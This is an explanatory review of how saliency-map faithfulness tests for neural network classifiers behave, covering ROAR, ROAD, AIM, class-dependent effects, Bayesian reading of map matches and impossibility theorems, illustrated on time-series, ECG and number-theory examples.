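Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a network's accuracy. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in a large set of photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from about 77 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so the altered photographs still contained most of the useful information.

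In each training and test picture, remove and retrain (ROAR) replaces the pixels that the saliency map ranks highest with the average value. It then trains new networks from scratch on the changed pictures and measures their accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should drop a lot, because the remaining pixels contain little information about the class.

The method was checked on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. The worst possible ranking put the 12 uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, deleting inputs in this order still lowered accuracy quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the informative inputs began to be deleted. On photographs, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine the maps from noisy copies of a photograph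 did much better.

But the map explains the original network, not the retrained one. In the data with a trough and an offset, suppose that the original network uses only the trough and the map correctly highlights it. Once the trough is removed, the retrained network can learn the offset instead, so accuracy doesn't fall. ROAR would count this as a failure of the map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the network and that redundant inputs are a problem, and they suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant inputs are removed.

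The shape and position of the deleted region can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on masks showing which pixels a map had ranked highest. For one saliency method, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full pictures.

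This problem would be severe for a trough. A perfect map marks ten neighbouring steps in each class B signal, and ROAR replaces them with a flat stretch. Class A signals have no trough, so their highest scores would probably be scattered. A new network could learn that a flat stretch means class B and classify nearly every signal correctly, so the perfect map would get one of the worst possible ROAR scores.

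### Interpolation and the reward for blur

Rong and colleagues' own method, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the deleted region hard to recognise by replacing each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. It does not retrain the network.

"A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods" compared rankings of eight saliency methods on small photographs. When a constant replaced the deleted pixels, the rankings from the two deletion orders had a correlation of about 0. Noisy interpolation raised the correlation to about 0.6 and made the rankings depend much less on retraining. ROAD took less than 1 per cent of ROAR's computing time.

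Interpolation can restore a trough instead of removing it. If a map ranks the eight inner steps highest, the test deletes them first and leaves the two outer steps at −3. A line between those two steps also lies at −3, so the trough returns almost unchanged and the output changes little. If the test deletes the outer steps too, the line connects the shoulders and the trough disappears. A map that ranks the flanks above the bottom could therefore score better or worse than it should, depending on how many steps the test deletes.

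*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that both tests, ROAR and ROAD, also reward blurred maps. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, yet Gaussian blur improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. A second kind of smoothing helped almost as often.

Connected gaps destroy more information than scattered ones. On bird photographs, networks retrained with a random half of the pixels deleted were still 71 per cent accurate. When the deleted half was one random rectangle, accuracy was only 28 per cent. In a signal, a single noisy step also carries little information about a trough that is still visible in its neighbours, so blur would probably help there too, although Song and colleagues tested only images.

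They also construct a case in which a map gets a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the network. There are two inputs, and only the first contains information about the class. The original map marks whichever input the network treats as important, while the altered map always marks the first. Deleting the first input removes the class information, so the altered map scores better. A map that always highlighted the trough, whatever the network does, would score well for the same reason.

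### Replacing values with adversarial ones

In *AIM* (May 2026), Hsieh, Fang and Wei propose replacement values that depend on the network. They make an adversarial copy of each input, with small changes chosen to make the network's answer worse. They set the size of the changes so that accuracy on the full copies is close to chance. The test then copies the altered values into the original, in both deletion orders. The replacement values stay close to the real ones, and nobody has to choose a neutral value.

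They compared AIM with zeroing and with a version of ROAD's interpolation on nine datasets of images, sounds and brain recordings. The table shows which saliency method ranked as the most faithful under each replacement. "Absolute" maps ignore the sign of the scores. SmoothGrad-squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and SmoothGrad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Type of input | AIM | Interpolation | Zeroing |
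|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Sound, over time | Gradient, absolute | Integrated gradients, absolute | Integrated gradients, absolute |
| Sound, over time and frequency | SmoothGrad, absolute | Gradient, signed | SmoothGrad, signed |
| Brain recordings, by electrode | SmoothGrad-squared | Integrated gradients, signed | Integrated gradients, signed |
| Brain recordings, over time | SmoothGrad-squared | Gradient × input, absolute | Integrated gradients, signed |
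| Brain recordings, by frequency | Gradient, signed | SmoothGrad, signed | SmoothGrad, signed |

The method that ranks best under AIM differs from the ones that rank best under interpolation and zeroing in all six rows, while interpolation and zeroing agree in four. Some of the differences are small. For images, the rescaled gap between AIM's two curves is 0.538 for SmoothGrad-CAM++ and 0.533 for Grad-CAM. Others are large. For sound over time and frequency, the signed gradient scores 0.657 with interpolation and 0.003 with AIM.

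The way AIM chooses its replacements may explain part of this. An adversarial change moves each value in whichever direction harms the prediction, so for small changes the effect of replacing a value is roughly proportional to the size of the gradient there, whatever its sign. AIM should therefore favour maps based on the size of the gradient, and four of its six winners are of this kind. A signed map ranks strongly negative gradients last, so replacing the "least relevant" values does as much harm as replacing the most relevant ones.

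Zeroing one step in the trough moves the averager's mean by about 0.03, while zeroing a background step moves it very little on average, so a map that highlights the trough scores well when the test zeroes steps. An adversarial copy would raise all 100 values of a class B signal by about 0.15. Each step would contribute equally, so the same map would score about 0 with AIM. Both results are correct for the averager because the two tests change the signal in different ways.

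AIM did do better than interpolation and zeroing in Hsieh and colleagues' own checks. A random ranking should show no gap between the two deletion orders. In the six averages, its gap was at most 0.003 with AIM but reached 0.088 with interpolation and 0.126 with zeroing. AIM also ranked the saliency methods most consistently across the two orders in 30 of 48 configurations, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeroing.

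Hsieh and colleagues say that a consistent test can still be biased. It can consistently favour the wrong method, and interpolation may give stable rankings because useful information survives the replacement. They leave tests on controlled artificial data with known features to future work, so their results don't show whether AIM would rank the correct map of a planted trough above an incorrect one.

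### When one class scores better than the other

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) reports that degradation scores on four real datasets often differed between classes. They suggest that a network may associate the replacement value with one class. If a flat line at zero resembles class A, replacing time steps with zeros damages class B predictions but may strengthen class A predictions. The replacements that worked best overall often had the largest differences between classes.

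The signals with a trough are the simplest example of this. Filling the highlighted steps with noise turns a class B signal into class A but leaves a class A signal in class A. A faithful map of class B might have a degradation score of 0.6, while every map of class A scores about 0, so the average of 0.3 describes neither class.

To reveal such cases, the 2025 study subtracts a penalty for the difference:

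DS_c = average DS − α · ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|

With two equally common classes and α = 1, this equals the lower of the two class scores. It would be 0 in the trough example, no matter how good the maps of class B were. The penalty is useful as a warning, but it doesn't show whether the maps or the replacement caused the difference.

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted features in 150-step signals and compared degradation scores with masks marking where the features were.

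The eight datasets had four kinds of feature between them, which were a shift in level, a smooth pulse, a sine wave and a gradual trend. Each signal contained one feature at a random position in noise with a standard deviation of 1. Both classes had the same kind of feature. In four datasets, its amplitude was 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1, and it was always 60 steps long. In the other four, its amplitude was always 2, but it was 30 steps long in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

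Each of the eight datasets had 1,000 training signals and 300 test signals. The team trained two architectures, ResNet and InceptionTime, and computed saliency maps with the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion. Accuracy was at least 90 per cent in every case except InceptionTime on pulses of different amplitude, where it was 72 per cent. For the deletion test, they replaced as many steps as the feature occupied, using zeros or noise.

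On average, maps for class 1 had the higher corrected AUC-PR in seven of the eight datasets, but maps for class 0 had the higher degradation score in six. For pulses of different length, integrated gradients of InceptionTime had a corrected AUC-PR of 0.71 in class 1 and 0.25 in class 0. Within each dataset and class, the average rank correlation between the two scores was between −0.18 and 0.29, so a map that matched the mask well was hardly more likely to do well in the deletion test.

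### What the disagreement means

Baer and colleagues conclude that the two scores measure different things and that the saliency methods really perform better for one class. The second conclusion is less secure. Pulses and sine waves with twice the amplitude stand out more from the noise, so ranking the steps by distance from the mean would also match the masks better in class 1. A higher AUC-PR could therefore come from the signals alone, and the study didn't include such a ranking for comparison.

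The degradation scores were also unexpectedly higher for class 0 than for class 1 in most datasets. Erasing part of a strong feature should make a class 1 signal look more like class 0, while erasing part of a weak one should only make a class 0 signal look even more like class 0. Every training signal contained a feature, so the networks had not been trained on signals without one, and perhaps they tended to put such signals in class 1.

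Rescaling may also have contributed. The team standardised the signals before training. If they standardised each signal separately, the background would partly reveal the class, as it does with rescaled troughs, because the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.71 in signals with a level shift of 2 and 0.90 in signals with a shift of 1. Replacement noise with a standard deviation of 1 would then make the quiet background of class 1 more like that of class 0, so replacing even the "least relevant" steps could damage the prediction. Replacing them with zeros would have the opposite effect, so rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

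The masks may also fail to mark what the networks use. Baer and colleagues suggest that, for level shifts, the saliency methods highlight the points where the level changes rather than the whole shifted stretch. They accept that a network may legitimately rely on such points, and that their AUC-PR would then underrate a good map. They also tested only signals with one channel and one local feature. The disagreement therefore doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong.

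The tests answer different questions, so the right one depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does this network's output depend on the trough in a way that separates the classes? | Filling and transplanting, in both classes, with a control |
| Which property of the trough matters? | Deepening, moving and smoothing |
| Does the map highlight the planted location? | A score against the mask |
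| Do highly ranked steps affect this network more than low-ranked ones? | Deletion in both orders, with several replacements and a random ranking |
| Do the highlighted steps contain information that a new network can't get elsewhere? | ROAR, if the shape of the deleted region doesn't reveal the class |

Editing the trough can often explain why a mask score and a degradation score conflict. Suppose a map matches the mask almost perfectly but has a degradation score near 0. If filling the trough removes most of the gap between the classes, the network relies on the trough, and the low degradation score probably comes from redundancy or a poor replacement. If filling and transplanting the trough both leave the output almost unchanged, the map highlights the planted feature but does not show what the network uses.

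In the opposite case, where the map misses the mask but has a high degradation score, the edit should target the places the map highlights. If those are the shoulders, for example, raising or lowering them without changing the trough would show whether the network measures the trough's depth against them.

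## How much a match tells, and whether it carries over to real signals

Editing the trough tests reliance directly, but people who read a published saliency map often can't run the network. They have to decide how far the map alone should change their minds. Bayes' rule answers this if one treats the highlighted trough as evidence:

odds after seeing the map = odds before × (hit rate / false-hit rate)

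The hit rate is how often the map highlights the trough when a network uses it, and the false-hit rate is how often it does so when a network doesn't use the trough.

Suppose the hit rate is 95 per cent, the false-hit rate is 85 per cent, and the reader starts out giving a 50 per cent chance that the network uses the trough. A match changes the odds to 95 to 85, which raises that chance only to 53 per cent. If the false-hit rate were 10 per cent, a match would raise it to 90 per cent. With the false-hit rate still at 85 per cent, even a perfect hit rate would raise it only to 54 per cent.

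The table keeps the hit rate at 95 per cent and varies the false-hit rate and the reader's initial belief.

| False-hit rate | Highlighted, belief was 20% | Highlighted, belief was 50% | Highlighted, belief was 90% | Not highlighted, belief was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 22% | 53% | 91% | 25% |
| 50% | 32% | 66% | 94% | 9% |
| 10% | 70% | 90% | 99% | 5% |

In the top row, a missing highlight is far more informative than a highlight. A highlight raises a reader's confidence only from 90 to 91 per cent, but the reader may remember the map as the reason for being sure.

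Most tests with planted features score maps only on networks that supposedly use the feature. This indicates the hit rate, but researchers seldom report the false-hit rate. It could well be high, since the watermark in Clark and colleagues' experiment received almost as much importance when it was useless as when it was informative.

More maps of the same network don't solve this. If the map simply follows the lowest values, it will highlight the trough in every signal, so the signals after the first add almost no evidence. Multiplying the odds by 95/85 for each of 50 signals would wrongly treat them as independent, and would raise belief that the network uses the trough from 50 to over 99 per cent.

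### A marker in the corner of a picture

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives figures for both kinds of network. According to its preface, an AI model wrote most of the textbook, but the code is public, so others can repeat the experiment.

One network learned to tell cats from cars using 300 small photographs of each. A second network learned from the same photographs, except that every car picture had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner. Birchfield then counted how often each map's highest point fell inside that square.

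| Network | Test pictures | Accuracy | Gradient map peaks in the corner | Grad-CAM peaks in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 86.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ordinary | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Marker-trained | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |
| Marker-trained | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |

The two networks differ almost as much as they could on marked pictures, but these are rates over pictures, and there is only one network of each kind. Judging a new network requires rates over networks. Laplace's rule of succession, a cautious way to estimate a rate from few trials, gives (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k successes in n trials. One hit in one network and no false hits in the other therefore give rates of 2/3 and 1/3, so a match would raise a belief of 50 per cent to only 67 per cent. The same results from ten networks of each kind would raise it to 92 per cent.

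The ordinary network's 0 per cent may not conflict with the results of Clark and colleagues, whose maps gave the watermark most importance even in networks that had never seen one. They used other saliency methods and measured average importance, and a watermark can have twice the average importance without containing the highest point of the map. Both results are compatible with a high false-hit rate for troughs. The map of a car image can peak in many places on the car, but the map of a signal with one trough and some noise has few places to peak outside the trough.

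The clean pictures are harder to interpret. Grad-CAM peaked in the empty corner of 92 per cent of them. Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector of a shortcut when the shortcut's trigger is absent. That may be right, since a network that relies on a marker in the corner depends on the corner even when it is empty. But a reader who saw only the map of a clean picture could not tell which feature the network detects in that region. The ordinary network's rate on clean pictures would also be useful, because it would show how often a map peaks in an empty corner for other reasons.

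In this experiment, removing the marker lowered the second network's accuracy from 98 to 63 per cent, so the shortcut could be found without the maps.

### From planted troughs to real ones

Suppose a saliency method has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-hit rate of 10 per cent on planted troughs. Either rate may be different on real signals. A deeper network may saturate more, so that its gradient misses troughs the network uses. Real noise may be smooth, which makes the surroundings useful to the network as well. The feature in real signals may be a slope or a rhythm instead of a trough. If the false-hit rate on real signals is 60 per cent, a highlight raises a 50 per cent chance that the network uses the trough to only 61 per cent, instead of 90.

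The starting odds that the network uses the trough are probably lower for real signals too. An experimenter who plants a trough leaves few other ways to classify the signals, whereas a heart recording contains dozens of features that might separate two groups of patients. Even with the original rates, a reader who starts out 20 per cent confident that the network uses the trough should be only 70 per cent confident after seeing a match.

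Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two popular mathematical properties of these methods don't make up for this. The first is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the reference input (or from an average over several). The second is linearity. If the network only adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score must depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

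Their theorem is about using one input's score to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds when that input changes a little. For any rule that makes this decision from the scores alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the lowest hit rate among all networks that fit one description, and 1 − specificity is the highest false-hit rate among all networks that fit the other. Sensitivity therefore never exceeds 1 − specificity, so a reader who knows nothing else about the network can't be sure of doing better than guessing at random.

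An example with a single input shows why. Let d be the depth of a one-step dip, with d = 3 in the signal and d = 0 in the reference, and let the output be 0 at d = 0. By completeness, the score equals the output at d = 3.

| How the output depends on d | Score | Effect of a slightly deeper dip |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at d = 1, then stays there | 1 | None |
| Rises by 1/3 per unit of depth | 1 | Output rises |
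| Rises to 2 at d = 2, then falls by 1 per unit | 1 | Output falls |
| Rises to 1.5 at d = 1.5, then falls by 1 per unit | 0 | Output falls |

The first three networks respond differently to a deeper dip despite having the same score, and the last two respond in the same way even though their scores differ. The signed gradient correctly predicts all four responses, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always does so for small enough changes.

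The theorem has two conditions. First, the networks considered must include ones that can follow any chosen pattern near the signal and vary freely elsewhere. Reasonably complex ReLU networks can do this, but purely linear ones can't. Second, the reference must lie outside the range of changes in question. Filling the dip breaks this condition because it moves the signal to d = 0, which is the reference. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to that change, and the score in the table is exactly how far the output would fall. In this example, integrated gradients show what removing the dip would do, but not whether a deeper dip would raise the output. When many time steps interact, a single score no longer has this simple meaning, as in the example with two unequal flanks.

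The theorem covers every network that could exist, but training produces only some of them, so it may not apply to trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. For a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, changed single inputs by up to 10 per cent of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient and two other local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing on images.

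The image results are less damaging than they seem because each input was a single pixel, which rarely matters much. A trough spans many steps, and none of the datasets contained signals. But the theorem also covers groups of inputs, so it would still apply if the whole trough were treated as one unit.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary scores fail even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues assume networks that can bend in many places. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead, and proves a positive result for such scores. Group scores suit a trough, because its bottom and shoulders mean little separately, but someone, or the network itself, has to find the right groups. *Sum-of-Parts* also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward. This seems a little unfair, since they recommend running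 the network on many altered inputs and measuring the effect. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs detect a small dependence more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

Tests with planted troughs can still be useful. The theorem shows that the formulas alone guarantee very little, so confidence has to come from how closely the tested networks resemble the one in use. A researcher can make them more alike by adding troughs to real recordings and training the same architecture on them, then measure both the hit rate and the false-hit rate. The researcher still has to guess which type of feature to plant, because nobody knows in advance what the real network uses.

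### Three maps of real data

GunPoint is a standard dataset of signals that track an actor's hand. In one class, the actor draws a gun from a holster, aims it and puts it back. In the other, the actor only points a finger. The pointing signals tend to end in a small trough because the empty hand swings slightly too far on its way down, while an actor with a gun has to guide it into the holster. The trough is therefore a real difference between the classes, and the way the data were recorded explains it.

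*Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) compared nine architectures and drew class activation maps for GunPoint. The maps highlighted the steep parts of the signals. We would expect this from a network that uses the dip, because the dip has steep flanks. But the arm's movement up and down is also steep, and both classes share it. Marking every large change between neighbouring values would produce a similar picture without a network. The history of the recordings explains why the dip is informative, but testing whether a network uses it would require filling the dip and running the network again.

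Altman (2026) was more careful in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra pathway in the heart activates part of the muscle too early. This can appear in a heart recording as a delta wave, a slow, slurred start to the QRS complex (the tall spike in each beat). Only 142 of the 66,951 recordings had the pattern.

Before making a Grad-CAM map of his convolutional network, Altman wrote down how he would interpret it. Importance at the start of the QRS complex would support the view that the network uses the delta wave. Importance on the ST segment and T wave, which follow the QRS complex, would suggest that it uses later changes in the beat that are also part of the condition. Importance on the flat baseline or at the ends of the recording would suggest that it uses an equipment artefact.

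The average importance was 0.59 on the QRS complex, 0.43 at its start, 0.29 on the baseline and 0.20 on the ST segment and T wave. By Altman's criteria, this supported the delta wave as the feature the network uses, but he concluded only that the network doesn't depend mainly on the baseline or the ends of the recording. The QRS complex is the tallest and steepest part of any heartbeat, so a map of almost any heart classifier might peak there. Altman suggests comparing the map with one for a network trained on a different diagnosis, which would help test this, but he didn't do it.

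Writing down the criteria first stopped Altman from fitting the interpretation to the map, but it couldn't lower the false-hit rate. If the map peaks at the QRS complex for 95 per cent of networks that use the delta wave and 90 per cent of those that don't, a peak there raises the probability that a network uses the delta wave from 50 to only 51 per cent. Importance was also higher on the complex as a whole than at its start, where the delta wave lies.

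Even if the weaker conclusion holds, the network could still be using a shortcut. The recordings came from two collections, and the condition was twice as common in one as in the other. A classifier trained to tell the collections apart had an AUC-ROC of 0.949 on the raw signals and about 0.90 after filtering. If the network recognised the collection from noise present throughout the recording, that cue would have no specific location, and the map could still peak at the QRS complex.

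Another difficulty with real signals is that a mask for the delta wave would depend on a program that marks where each wave begins and ends, and the delta wave itself seems to disturb the measurement. In Altman's analysis of missed cases, the recording device measured narrower QRS complexes in the cases his final system missed than in those it found (a median of 103 against 140 milliseconds). A widely used open-source program of this kind measured wider complexes in the missed cases (136.5 against 96 milliseconds).

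The third example comes from number theory. In *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026), a collection of tutorials, Qi trains a convolutional network on elliptic curves. The input for each curve is a sequence of 1,229 numbers, one per prime, based on how many solutions the curve's equation has modulo that prime. The network predicts whether the curve's rank is 0 or 1, with 99.88 per cent accuracy on new curves. The rank is roughly the number of independent infinite families of rational solutions to the equation.

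Mathematicians already knew that the average sequences for the two ranks oscillate in opposite directions, a pattern they call murmurations. In Qi's data, the averages differ most at small primes. He averaged the signed gradient over many curves at several stages of training. The resulting map looked like noise after the first pass through the data but was concentrated at small primes by the seventh.

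This is better evidence than the heartbeat map because the early map acts as a control. The inputs and architecture were the same at both stages, so the concentration must have come from learning. A separate network that saw only the first 100 primes was 99.51 per cent accurate, which confirms that small primes contain nearly all the information needed but doesn't show that the first network ignores the larger ones.

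Qi's map shows the network giving weight to a region where people already knew the signal was strongest, and he says that the network did not independently discover murmurations. The same limit applies to a trough the reader already knew about. The map may confirm that the network gives weight to those time steps, but the reader supplied the idea that they form a trough and that the trough matters. Claiming a discovery would require a map that highlighted an unexpected region, and then a separate test of what was there.

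### Do people learn more from a more accurate map?

Even a perfectly accurate map is of limited use if people can't work out the network's rule from it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 participants and signals much like those in the examples here. Each signal was a random walk of 200 steps, with a 30-step peak planted in one class and a 30-step valley in the other. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the planted feature was hard to find without help.

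Participants saw each signal with a heat map and predicted how an AI would classify the signal. They did 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without feedback. For one group, the heat map covered the planted feature exactly. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the heat map sideways so that it overlapped the feature by 85, 70 or 55 per cent.

| Overlap with the feature | Average accuracy of predictions | Participants who named the right rule |
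|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. More accurate maps helped, but unevenly. Participants' accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100, but differed negligibly between 70 and 55. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher at 85. A small improvement in a method's mask score may therefore make no difference to the people who use it, though the study can't show where the threshold lies.

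Participants were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test signals correctly, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 named peaks and valleys as the rule; nine described something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. The heat map showed where the feature was, but participants had to notice for themselves whether the signal went up or down there, and some described only the coloured regions.

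The study used no real network. The researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance, so a heat map that matched the planted feature was correct by definition. For a trained network, such a map could be wrong. Every participant saw a heat map, so the results don't show whether a badly placed one is worse than none. Real saliency maps have other faults, such as scattered highlights, that may affect people differently from a sideways shift.

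Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to the quality of the map. With fully correct maps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55 per cent overlap, where predictions were barely better than guessing, 37 per cent still agreed. If the two kinds of map are equally likely, a reader's feeling that they understand the AI raises the probability that the map is fully correct from 50 to only 61 per cent.
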